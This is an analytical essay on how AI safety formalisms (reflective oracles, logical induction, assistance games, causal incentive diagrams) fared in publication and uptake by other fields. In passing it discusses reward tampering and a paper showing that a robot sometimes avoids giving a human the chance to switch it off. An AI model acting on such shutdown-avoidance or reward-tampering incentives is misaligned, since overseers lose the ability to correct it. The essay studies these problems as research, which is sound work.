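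The public reviews of MIRI's work also don't cover its most distinctive formalisms, reflective oracles and logical induction. Reflective oracles were not among the five results. Logical induction was, but MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only two people assessed it, and Open Philanthropy did not publish their reviews. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's account of a later, "very positive" review of logical induction by a researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning. That review helped MIRI get $3.75 million over three years, though Open Philanthropy added that its advisers' arguments, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research's value.

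The clearest published objection to a missing formalism comes from philosophy. Under functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent considers what would happen if the theory recommended a different action, much like intervening on the shared program in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions to a paper on the theory, which the journal then rejected. He granted that the paper made a significant point, but found that it was unclear and did not relate its ideas well to the existing literature.

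He also objected that the theory requires an agent to suppose something mathematically false, and that nobody has a good model of how to do that. Mathematicians suppose false things in order to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If the agent reasoned this way, supposing that the theory recommended defection would let it conclude both that its twin cooperates and that its twin defects. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as their main open question. The five-and-ten problem exposes the same gap, so here the reviewer was asking for more new mathematics.

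## Where the papers were published and who cites them

Only a few of these papers have public reviews, but all have a publication record. In the table below, a main venue is one that AI researchers from many subfields read, and a specialist venue serves a single subfield.

| Work | Mathematics | Year | Where it appeared | Kind of venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Extended | 2016 | NeurIPS | Main conference |
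| Off-switch game | Extended | 2017 | IJCAI, after an AAAI workshop | Main conference |
| *Agent Incentives* | Extended | 2021 | AAAI | Main conference |
| Reward tampering | Extended | 2021 | *Synthese* | Philosophy journal |
| Causal games | Extended | 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence* | Main journal |
| Reflective oracles | New | 2015 | LORI | Specialist workshop |
| Grain of truth | New | 2016 | UAI | Main conference |
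| Logical induction, full paper | New | 2016 | Online | Preprint |
| Logical induction, short paper | New | 2017 | TARK | Specialist conference |
| Cartesian frames | New | 2020–21 | Forum posts, then online | Preprint |

Four of the five extensions appeared at a main venue. Of the new objects, only reflective oracles did, through the grain of truth paper, and only if we count UAI, the conference on uncertainty in AI. UAI is much smaller than NeurIPS or AAAI, but it is an established conference in the field.

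The shorter papers on new objects went to meetings of logicians, economists and philosophers. Fallenstein and colleagues published a five-page paper in the proceedings of LORI, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* is a 15-page paper from TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. The full paper on logical induction remained a preprint, which Garrabrant and colleagues posted on 12 September 2016 and were still revising in December 2020.

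Being a preprint can affect a paper's reputation regardless of its content. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, rates the paper's credibility three out of five on its *Logical Inductors* page, based entirely on the preprint server that hosts the paper.

The conferences' subject labels also differed. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the assistance game as a poster under "Ranking and Preference Learning", "Game Theory and Econometrics" and "Active Learning". None of these labels is about safety, which fits how most of the paper's reviewers read it. By 2021, AAAI had a label for "Safety, Robustness & Trustworthiness", which Everitt and colleagues used for *Agent Incentives*. The causal work therefore had an advantage that no paper from 2015 or 2016 had, because a main conference now had a category for safety research.

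The table makes extending an old formalism look easier than it was, because it lists works that became well known. Everitt and colleagues note that *Agent Incentives* replaced two earlier preprints. The first dates from 2019, so the theory took two years to reach AAAI. ICML's rejection of an assistance-game paper in 2018 is another sign of the difficulty.

Later causal papers had an easier route to publication. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reported that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 and that it went on to publish four papers in major AI conferences and journals. The group lists three papers at AAAI in 2022. One is the paper on path-specific objectives. Another extended the complete test for value of information to diagrams with several decisions, and the third showed that a system can have an incentive to make unfair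 predictions even when its training labels are fair. Each new paper could rely on definitions that the conference had already accepted, which may be one of the practical benefits of working within a known formalism.

### What citation counts can measure

Scopus, a database that mainly covers journals, books and conference proceedings, lists 50 citations of the reward tampering article by Everitt and colleagues. Longterm Wiki lists 39 citations of *Logical Induction* and marks one of them as "influential". These figures aren't enough to rank the two groups, because they come from different sources and neither covers the assistance-game paper.

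A single database would make the counts comparable but would still favour work in large fields. Many researchers study how to learn rewards from behaviour, and any of them might cite the assistance game without using it. Far fewer work on uncertainty about unproved mathematics, so even a paper that dominates that field can have few citations. In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues also posted their paper to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an archive for theoretical computer scientists, where it is the only report under the keyword "logical uncertainty".

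Citation counts are also a poor guide to how a theory is used. Some later work on assistance games applies the theory, such as *AssistanceZero*, and some extends it, such as the algorithms of July 2026. Logical induction has been used less, and in more theoretical work. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted its central idea, while *ARCHES* and Levine's survey mostly discuss what it could offer.

Some of the assistance game's uptake comes from its inventors. Anca Dragan, one of them, also co-wrote the papers on the faster planning method and on literal and pedagogic humans, as well as *AssistanceZero*. Stuart Russell, another, co-wrote two of those three. The same is true of reflective oracles, where Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor co-wrote both the 2016 grain of truth paper and its sequel. Cole Wyeth announced the sequel in 2025 in *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, explaining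 that it was still waiting for a journal "because peer review is slow". Google's theory of embedded agents is a clearer sign of outside interest, since its lead researchers came from work on multi-agent learning.

### An old game with a new result

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, published at AAAI in 2025, cites the original off-switch paper and changes its theory. In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the robot's action, and the robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational human decide. In the new version, each side can know things the other doesn't. Even when both play optimally and the human is perfectly rational, the robot sometimes avoids giving her the chance to switch it off.

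A version of the drinks problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot has prepared a pot that is equally likely to hold coffee or tea, and its owner is equally likely to want either. Only the robot knows what is in the pot, and only the owner knows which drink she wants. She can let the robot pour or stop it, but it can't tell her what is in the pot. She gets 10 points for the right drink, loses 1 for unwanted coffee and loses 10 for unwanted tea. If the robot never pours, she gets 0.

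If the robot always waits for the owner's decision, an owner who wants tea should let it pour. She gets tea half the time and coffee half the time, for an average of 4.5 points. An owner who wants coffee is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points, so she may as well refuse. The average over both kinds of owner is 2.25 points.

The robot and its owner do better if the robot pours coffee without waiting and waits only when the pot holds tea. The coffee earns 10 or −1, for an average of 4.5. When the robot waits, its owner can infer that the pot holds tea, so she accepts only if she wants tea, for an average of 5. The overall average is 4.75 points, the highest any pair of strategies can reach here. She would have stopped the robot half the time it poured coffee, but if it waited every time to give her that choice, she could no longer infer from its waiting what the pot holds.

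The paper keeps the off-switch game's basic structure and removes only the assumption that the human has full knowledge. This is easy to do with a well-understood formalism, because game theory already had a theory of private information.

### Five other explanations

The table alone can't separate the type of mathematics from other things that might have helped the extensions into main venues:

- Experienced co-authors know what a conference expects and how to present a result.
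- Experiments give reviewers something to judge besides definitions and theorems.
- A large receiving field supplies more reviewers who care about the subject, and more papers to cite it.
- Some researchers put little effort into publishing at conferences, so their papers are missing because nobody sent them.
- Work on a question that a field has already posed needs less justification than work on a question its authors posed themselves.

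For the assistance game, no comparison can separate Russell's influence from the effect of the formalism's familiarity. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student advised by the paper's other three authors, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell (Filan, 2021). Russell had also co-written the paper that posed IRL in 2000, so the formalism was familiar partly because he had helped to create it.

Elsewhere, some pairs of papers hold one or two of these things roughly constant:

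| Papers compared | What stays about the same | What differs | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles; grain of truth | The new object, two of the authors | The question, one co-author, length | LORI; UAI |
| Grain of truth; logical induction | Institution, year, new mathematics | Whether the question was already known | UAI; preprint |
| Fallenstein's two papers of 2015 | Author, year | Type of mathematics | LORI; a theorem-proving conference |
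| Taylor's quantilizers; grain of truth | Author, year | Type of mathematics, question, co-authors | AAAI workshop; UAI |
| The off-switch game; its reanalysis | The game, year | Authors and institutions | IJCAI; the AGI conference |
| Everitt's early and later work | Author | Type of mathematics, employer, period | Mostly specialist; mostly main |

### What the pairs suggest

The grain of truth paper is the best evidence that a paper built on an unfamiliar object can get into a main conference. None of its authors was a professor, it reports no experiments, and its central object, the reflective oracle, was a year old and almost unknown. Its advantage was that reviewers could judge it by the problem it solved. FHI announced the result as the solution to a longstanding open problem in game theory and mentioned reflective oracles only as the means of solving it.

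Leike may also have helped, since he had studied AIXI, a formalism that had appeared at AI conferences before. According to ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, his theoretical work on Solomonoff-style prediction and AIXI-like agents appeared at AISTATS in 2016 and twice at IJCAI in 2017. Reviewers there were evidently willing to accept papers about ideal agents that nobody could build, which weakens the suggestion that agent foundations papers failed simply because they were abstract or uncomputable.

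The logical induction paper introduced an equally new object and came from the same institute in the same year, but its problem had no agreed test for a solution. That difference is consistent with where the papers were published. However, the authors may never have submitted the full paper to a main conference. Its length would have made that difficult, and they did prepare a version short enough for TARK.

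Benja Fallenstein's 2015 papers allow a comparison between a new formalism and an established one. Fallenstein and colleagues published the reflective oracle, the new formalism, at LORI. Open Philanthropy lists the paper on HOL, the established logic, in that year's proceedings of the Interactive Theorem Proving conference. Both venues are specialist. Using HOL led to a full-length paper and a reader who could recognise the paper's difficulty, but not to a general AI audience.

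Taylor's record is evidence against the claim. According to dblp, a bibliography of computer science, the paper on quantilizers appeared at an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society in 2016. Quantilizers need only ordinary probability, and any machine learning reviewer could follow them. Taylor's paper on reflective oracles and the grain of truth appeared at UAI the same year. If familiar mathematics mattered most, the quantilizers paper should have been at UAI and the other at the workshop.

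Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first presented the off-switch game at the same workshop, in February 2017, and published the full version in the main track at IJCAI later that year. Wängberg and colleagues published their reanalysis in 2017 too, at the much smaller conference on artificial general intelligence. Both papers used standard game theory, so the mathematics can't explain why only one appeared in a main venue. Hadfield-Menell's group at Berkeley had more experience of such conferences and had the original idea, which is usually easier to publish than a refinement. Wängberg and colleagues may also have preferred the smaller meeting, where most readers already cared about the subject.

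Everitt's career seems at first the best test, because he used both kinds of mathematics. His early work, mostly with Hutter at the Australian National University, concerned idealised agents like AIXI. He published a 2015 paper on decision theory with Leike and Hutter at a specialist conference on algorithmic decision theory, and later papers at the AGI conference. After he moved to DeepMind and turned to influence diagrams, he published regularly at AAAI and in journals.

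But the move changed his employer and co-authors as well as his formalism, and AI safety was becoming more accepted during those years. In 2017, while still in Hutter's group, he published a paper at IJCAI that used an ordinary MDP to study agents whose reward signal is corrupted. Because he used a familiar model before changing employer, the paper supports the case for familiar models, although it also had experiments and co-authors from DeepMind.

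Carey recalls in his thesis that he and Everitt discussed Pearl's causal models at FHI in 2019, and that the models seemed relevant to the problems they were working on. If that is why he changed formalisms, some of the later success may reflect a good match between the mathematics and the question, which would have helped whether or not reviewers already knew the formalism.

Experiments explain less about where the papers were published than one might expect. The assistance-game paper included a grid experiment, but one NIPS (2016) reviewer still asked for real data. *Agent Incentives* and the grain of truth paper reached main conferences with theorems alone. Experiments probably mattered more for citations. Leike and Paul Christiano, who had each co-written a paper on reflective oracles, also co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which ML Anthology lists at NeurIPS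 in 2017. It describes training agents in simulated environments using people's comparisons of short clips, and it became one of the starting points for RLHF, whereas no paper on reflective oracles gave engineers anything they could run.

Researchers' effort to publish is the hardest explanation to check, because conferences rarely disclose rejected submissions. Garrabrant first posted Cartesian frames on a forum, so the venue reflects a choice of audience at least as much as reviewers' judgment. The same may be true of the full paper on logical induction, which has gone through five versions without appearing in a journal.

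## What safety research gave back to causal inference, game theory and inverse reinforcement learning

The only evidence that safety research has given something back is that researchers with no safety aim use or extend a theorem or definition that safety researchers produced first. A sequel by the original authors doesn't count. This kind of acceptance is the hardest to earn, but theories built on older formalisms ought to do well, because researchers in the fields they borrowed from can read the results without learning a new formalism.

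### Value of information with several decisions

Everitt and colleagues' complete test for value of information covers only one decision, but most agents make many. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed a test for several decisions in 2000. It deletes an arrow into a decision if the arrow carries no information, given the agent's other observations, about the utility that decision can affect. It then searches again, because deleting one arrow can make another useless. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the deleted observations are worthless. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the converse, that if an observation of a chance event survives the test, it is valuable in some problem with the same graph.

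The theorem covers diagrams with sufficient recall, also called soluble diagrams, in which the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. The proof requires constructing, for every surviving arrow, a problem in which the agent does worse without that arrow. With one decision, the problem can be a coin flip that the agent sees and earns a point for matching. With two decisions, this construction can fail, because if the agent also sees the coin at the second decision and only that decision determines the score, seeing it at the first doesn't help.

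The solution was to give the second decision another task. In a simple version, the agent's first decision is which of two boxes to open. The boxes are numbered 0 and 1, and each contains a random digit, also 0 or 1. At the second decision, the agent sees the coin and the open box's number and digit, then names a box and a digit. It earns one point if the digit is right for the box it named, and another if the box number matches the coin, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The agent can be sure of the first point only by naming the open box, so it is certain of both points only if it opened the box that matches the coin. If it sees the coin at the first decision, it earns 2 points. If it doesn't, it earns 1.75 on average. For longer chains, the proof gives every later decision along the way a similar task.

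The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own earlier choice. Suppose an agent has to set two switches the same way. The test keeps the arrow from the first switch to the second, but remembering the first choice has no value because the agent can set both switches to the left every time.

The theorem matters for safety because some optimal policy will ignore an overseer's instruction unless the instruction is worth observing. It also saves planners a lot of work by identifying worthless observations they can drop. For a yes-or-no decision, going from three yes-or-no observations to two cuts the number of possible rules from 256 to 16.

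*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) goes beyond soluble diagrams. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and leaves a one-word note for its later self, which hasn't seen the coin and must say which side is up. The best way to write the note depends on how it will be read, and the best way to read it depends on how it was written, so neither rule can be settled first. An assistance game has the same structure if we treat the human and the robot as one agent, as Kenton and colleagues' method does.

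In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim, who work on causal inference, gave conditions under which an observation has no value even in such diagrams. Carey and colleagues later proved that one of these conditions is necessary across a wide class of graphs. The main obstacle was that the answer might also be available at another decision and be passed on from there in a single digit, making the observation under study redundant. They solved this by making the answer too long to fit in the message. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining conditions are necessary.

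Lee co-wrote that paper, which answers a question from his own field in his own notation. It contributes to causal inference, but there is little sign that anyone outside safety has built on either theorem. *Functional Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which searches for the best way to intervene on a system, takes its definition of a policy from Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) cites van Merwijk and colleagues, but it comes from the Oxford researchers behind causal games. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, which Lee wrote with Bareinboim and Junzhe Zhang, discusses at length which variables an agent should observe, but its bibliography lists no work led by Everitt, Carey, Hammond, Richens or Skalse.

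### Whether capable agents need a model of the world

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem concerns what an agent must know if it copes with every change in its environment. Suppose a robot earns a point for predicting whether a lawn will get wet, and rain wets it on 80% of days. Someone then announces that, with probability *q*, a cover will keep the lawn dry whatever the weather. The chance of a wet lawn is now 0.8(1 − *q*), so a robot that always predicts well switches from "wet" to "dry" when *q* passes 37.5%. An observer who sees where it switches can calculate the 80% from that value of *q*.

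The same method reveals causes. If someone also fixes the barometer's needle at "fair", the switching point should stay the same, because barometers don't affect the weather. If someone could raise the air pressure itself, the switching point should move. A robot that knew only that barometer readings and rain go together would get the first case wrong. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities of everything relevant to its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems of a certain kind. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

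The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the variables that matter to its utility, which excludes most tasks with several steps. The successor, *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, removes that restriction and needs no changes in the environment. It assumes an agent that can pursue many long goals in a fixed environment it observes fully. Suppose a coffee machine works 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between the goal that it works at most *r* times in 100 attempts and the goal that it works more than *r* times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes when *r* reaches about 70. Longer goals give more precise estimates of such probabilities, while an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model.

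Both theorems show that an outside observer can recover a model by watching the agent's choices over a huge range of situations. The strongest objection is that this doesn't show the agent "contains" the model, in the sense of storing or using it. The conditions are also severe. Carey's point that real systems cope with only some changes counts against the first theorem, and the second needs an agent that observes its environment completely, which few do. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by bounding the error for imperfect agents, but its guarantee weakens as the agent fails more often or handles only shorter goals.

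These theorems fit the test awkwardly, because causal inference researchers were already asking whether good decisions require causal knowledge, and safety was only part of the reason for asking. The second theorem is the clearest extension of the first so far, and the two have two authors in common.

### Several theories called causal games

Hammond and colleagues published their causal games in 2023, but at least two other groups have used the name for something else. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019) studied players who know that a fixed causal mechanism governs their environment but don't know which one. Bareinboim's group at Columbia University has also used the name.

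*Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which hidden circumstances, such as a judge's mood, affect both the prisoners' sentences and their instincts. If the prisoners ignore their instincts, the only equilibrium is for both to betray, and each loses 1.9. If their instincts are good, they lose nothing by following them, but if their instincts are bad, they lose about 2.4 by following them and nothing by doing the opposite. The ordinary payoff table is the same in both cases, so the prisoners can't use it to work out whether to trust their instincts. The paper therefore defines a game from a structural causal model in which a player can follow an instinct, override it, or notice it and then decide.

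Their framework draws mainly on Pearl and on Bareinboim's earlier work, and it treats Hammond and colleagues' causal games as a related approach with limitations. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) extend the framework to games with several moves. They criticise multi-agent influence diagrams because the arrows need not be causal. Hammond and colleagues had already addressed this problem, but Maiti and Bareinboim mention their work only in a footnote.

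*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) builds on the Columbia framework and lists Hammond and colleagues as related work on simultaneous games, although the applicant moves first in Hammond and colleagues' hiring example. It also cites Richens and Everitt, among others, for the claim that theories of rational choice fail for AI agents, but their theorem doesn't show this. In 100 test games, letting a leader and a follower choose between instinct and deliberation never improved their total payoff over the standard solution. A follower who sees the leader's move and makes the best reply has no reason to care whether the leader chose it by instinct.

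In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) studied a problem that seems well suited to causal games. An insurer publishes a formula that sets premiums from a car's colour and safety features, both of which predict claims. Adding safety features lowers both a driver's premium and her risk, but repainting the car lowers only her premium. The insurer can base its formula on causes alone or add effects that drivers can't manipulate, and the authors prove that adding those effects is never worse for two common kinds of driver objective. They take the game from economics and the causal model from Pearl, and compare their work mainly with research on people who game classifiers, the only source of methods they regard as directly applicable.

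The best example of safety research contributing to these fields is *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, in which Sebastian Benthall and Alan Lujan set out to model the economics of computing systems. They change the definition of the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which comes from causal incentive analysis, in two ways. Decisions can have constraints, such as a rule that a consumer can't spend more than she has. Some variables can also be open inputs with no assigned probabilities, which lets a modeller join small models into larger ones.

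The paper's first example is a consumer who lives for two periods and starts the second with her savings from the first, plus interest. The modeller splits the problem at savings and solves the second period first. She spends everything in that period, so the only choice left is how much to spend in the first. Repeating such a model over time gives a decision process that is more general than a POMDP, because the modeller can specify what an agent remembers and what penalty it incurs for remembering, instead of assuming that it updates its beliefs perfectly. The paper extends the definition of a SCIM but doesn't use the incentive theorems that safety researchers had wanted SCIMs for.

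Economists don't appear to have taken up the solution to the grain of truth problem, although the problem came from game theory. One reason may be that the solution relies on computability theory, which few economists use.

### Which rewards behaviour can reveal

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), worked out which of these reward functions remain possible given each kind of evidence. If a person is Boltzmann-rational and the robot knows β, the discount factor and how the world works, two kinds of ambiguity remain even with unlimited data. One is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. The rewards for entering and leaving the kitchen, which cancel each other out, are an example.

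The other arises when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a coffee machine works nine times in ten and jams otherwise, while tea never fails and is worth 8 points. If the owner values coffee at 10 and a jam at 0, pressing the coffee button is worth 9 on average. It is also worth 9 if she values coffee at 0 and a jam at 90. With β at 1, she presses the coffee button 73% of the time in either case. Her choices show that the coffee button beats tea by exactly one point on average, whereas those of a perfectly rational owner who always pressed it would show only that it was at least as good. Neither owner's choices show whether she likes coffee or jams.

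The ambiguity doesn't matter while the old machine lasts, because coffee is the better choice under both reward functions. But if the robot buys a machine that never jams, coffee is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, so tea is the better choice under the second. Skalse and colleagues generalized this into the principle that an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer.

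Researchers without a safety aim had reached part of this result first. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that behaviour under the Boltzmann model determines rewards only up to shaping. They also found conditions under which observing someone in two environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The clearest extension of Skalse and colleagues' classification is Skalse and Abate's own work on what happens when the human model is wrong.

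*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* deals with the ambiguity differently. Its example is a car following another on a highway, filmed by a drone. If the driver's reward is an unknown multiple of the distance between the cars, the same footage fits any multiple, positive or negative. The paper looks for a policy that does at least as well as the driver under every reward function still possible, rather than trying to identify the reward. It is mainly concerned with cases where the driver may have seen something the drone didn't record, such as the front car's tail light.

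### How much came back, and how soon

By this test, work in shared formalisms has given back slightly more than work with new objects. The SCIM appeared in 2021 and reached economic modelling in 2026. Reflective oracles took ten years to reach Google's theory of multi-agent learning. Mayer generalised the idea behind finite factored sets after four years, though he has also written with Garrabrant. Logical induction has prompted related theories, but Demski, a MIRI researcher, co-wrote the one that most clearly builds on it, the theory of bounded inductive rationality.

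A shared formalism also makes it easier for others to find the same result independently. Bareinboim's group proved the single-decision test for value of information independently of Everitt and colleagues, Cao and colleagues reached part of the reward result first, and several groups developed some kind of causal game. Those fields would probably have had much of these results without safety research. It's harder to say that about the reflective oracle. Game theorists had worked on the grain of truth problem for more than twenty years without finding a solution, and most of them still don't use reflective oracles.

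## Arguments for adapting old formalisms and for inventing new ones

Researchers have to choose a formalism long before they can tell whether anyone else will use the results, so the people who made these choices relied on arguments about method. Several of them wrote those arguments down.

### What comes with a borrowed formalism

The Causal Incentives Working Group argues that it can draw on existing work because its diagrams build on causality and influence diagrams, two well-researched subjects. Two exchanges with readers of a summary it posted online in 2021 are examples. One reader asked whether every multi-agent influence diagram has a subgame perfect equilibrium. It does if each agent can coordinate its separate decisions with a shared coin flip, and the group could cite Koller and Milch's result that agents with sufficient recall don't need the coin. Another reader sent two papers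 from the medical literature on policies that act only along some causal paths. The group replied that one looked relevant to its current work, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language".

A common notation also makes rival proposals easier to compare. Everitt and colleagues drew several remedies for reward tampering as causal influence diagrams. An agent with a frozen reward function has no reason to find out whether the function is wrong, and a later version of the agent, with a different function, may abandon its plans. An assistance game scores the robot by a hidden parameter θ, which the robot can't change. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, but must infer it without ever observing it. The diagrams make this trade-off clear, although both designs were first developed without them.

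MIRI borrowed a formalism for a different reason when it worked on HOL. It partly wanted to push the designers of theorem provers towards tools for systems that change over time, and Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, was well placed to do that. Soares explained that nobody at MIRI wanted to build AI systems out of theorem provers. Progress was slow because HOL needed further development first.

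*Out of Control* (2025), a position paper, argues that alignment researchers should adopt control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep systems such as aircraft on course. It says that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise and techniques hard to compare. This is a good reason to formalise, but a new formalism would also solve these problems once enough people had learned it. Control theory's advantage is that many engineers already know it. But it also separates the controller from the system it steers, so anyone who adopts it for alignment also adopts the Cartesian boundary.

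### When the tool chooses the problem

Carey spent years working on causal incentives. At the end of his thesis, he advises researchers to work backwards from safety concerns and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

His example is an AI system that should explain its decisions. A bank, for instance, might want its loan model to explain refusals. Response incentives can show which facts about an applicant an ideal model would respond to, but not how much each fact counted or whether the bank's model can explain itself at all. A researcher who began with the diagrams might well study only the first of these questions.

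Career pressures make this more likely. A member of the causal group once conceded online that the group hadn't engaged much with safety problems in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates. The member expected to do more on safety now that part of the framework was in place. Carey and Everitt's work on shutdown partly bears out that expectation. It began with a safety problem and used the group's formalism throughout, but it ended with conditions that a causal diagram's arrows alone can't express.

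A funder can guard against the same risk by asking researchers to criticize a borrowed model as well as extend it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does this in its call for work on training dynamics (how a neural network's weights change as it learns), which invites researchers to develop existing models further and to examine their theoretical assumptions critically. One question is whether such a model can predict how sensitive the weights are to the training data.

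### Questions that fit established methods badly

Soares defended the use of unusual mathematics in reply to a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* who thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". He said that they thought differently on purpose, and that a small group adds most by working on questions that fit established methods badly. He agreed that double Q-learning, which one adviser had held up as a model, was a good kind of research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He also hoped that some deep problems are not especially hard, only ill-suited to the usual tools. He thought MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

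One of his examples comes from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and gets $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory leaves the $1,000 and gets the million, but it does badly in medical versions of the problem. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a liking for a harmless chewing gum. The evidential agent gives up the gum because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene, even though giving it up doesn't prevent the illness.

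Soares and Fallenstein wanted one simple rule that does better than each theory where that theory fails. They used a causal graph to represent a non-causal dependency between the output of the agent's program and the predictor's earlier forecast. Intervening on the output then changes the forecast, so the agent leaves the $1,000. The intervention doesn't change the gene, so the agent chews the gum. The rule leaves open the same question as the five-and-ten problem.

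The tools in this example were old, as was Löb's theorem, which MIRI used to prove that programs like FairBot can cooperate. Soares said that MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had a large body of theory for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would gladly use better tools when they became available. In practice, MIRI often borrowed tools from unexpected places and invented new ones when those didn't work.

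Soares described one such failure. Solomonoff induction predicts sequences of bits, so one way to apply it to logic is to let each bit record whether one mathematical sentence is true, then teach the predictor arithmetic by giving it the axioms. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, and this method treats them as independent. If each had a probability of 99%, the probability that the first thousand were all true would be only about 0.004%, and the probability for the whole infinite set is zero. The predictor can't update on an event with probability zero, so it can't learn that the axioms hold. He acknowledged that there are many other ways to apply Solomonoff induction to logic.

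The weak point in his argument is that specialists may have neglected a question because they saw little value in it. A reviewer's verdict on the delays paper could support either his argument or this objection. That October, Soares told critics online that the paper's proof had taken less than a week, and that the impressive step was when Garrabrant realised which two abilities to formalise. If he was right, the question was easy once someone had asked it, but the reviewers took that ease as a sign that the paper contributed little.

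Soares admitted that it is very hard to convey the mathematical intuitions behind such choices, and he expected a track record to make them easier to judge. A critic objected online that an Open Philanthropy officer had spent over 100 hours on MIRI's work and remained unconvinced. The critic wrote that blaming this on a failure to understand made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and lost. The favourable review of logical induction somewhat supports Soares's judgement, though it concerned only one result.

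Carey's advice conflicts with MIRI's method as well as his own group's, because MIRI mostly did not work backwards from imagined disasters. Soares said its researchers imagined designing a safe AI system with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they didn't know how to overcome even then. One was that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. Some advisers expected real systems to use rules of thumb. Soares replied that these probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work.

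### Simple ideas and crisp problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different argument in an email, written before the reviews began, that Soares published with his replies. He expected techniques usable in a real AI system to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and he expected reviewers to think they could have come up with them too. He took a difficult-looking MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were still confused. He gave Pearl's causal models as an example of the right order, in which a simple core concept comes first and complicated theorems about it follow.

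Yudkowsky also thought that most of the benefit comes from stating a problem clearly enough for people to see that it is open. For example, people at first joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI system's off switch. Then someone realises that utility indifference, which compensates a system for being shut down, is an unsolved problem. The next step would be a solution for an agent with unlimited computing power, and one that works with real machine learning would come much later. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who knows it also knows what needs fixing.

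This argument doesn't favour inventing new objects. Utility indifference can be stated with ordinary utilities and probabilities, and the off-switch game used standard game theory to pose a related problem just as crisply. The assistance game may have the kind of simple core Yudkowsky had in mind, since it can be explained in one sentence. On his account, it is not a fault that its theory is "quite straightforward", as one reviewer called it. But many trivial ideas can also be explained in three paragraphs, so reviewers can't use length to tell them from useful ones.

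### Who can tell when a theory is wrong

Alex Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that the field is not really mathematics and not really science. In the classical view, scientists test theories against observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Neither method is enough to evaluate a logical inductor, since even a perfect proof can't show that the definition captures good reasoning.

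Defenders of this kind of theory can point to Alan Turing, who worked out what computers can do before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. But his successors could build and test the machines. Researchers who want a theory of superhuman agents may get only one chance at the decisive experiment, which would make a theory both more valuable and harder to check.

In his talk *Reform AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2023) says that progress in science generally needs empirical data or a clear mathematical theory. Either one gives researchers an external way to find out when they are wrong. He thought that alignment had only recently begun to have either, and he advised starting wherever progress is possible.

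A borrowed formalism already has readers who can do some of this checking. It took a specialist to find the gap in the delays paper's main lemma and to doubt that the paper needed its own framework. But such readers don't always check. Influence diagrams had many users, yet the faulty 1999 proof about value of information had no correct replacement for about twenty years. Even fewer people can check work on reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues pointed out the missing proof in the 2016 grain of truth paper, and two of them had co-written that paper.

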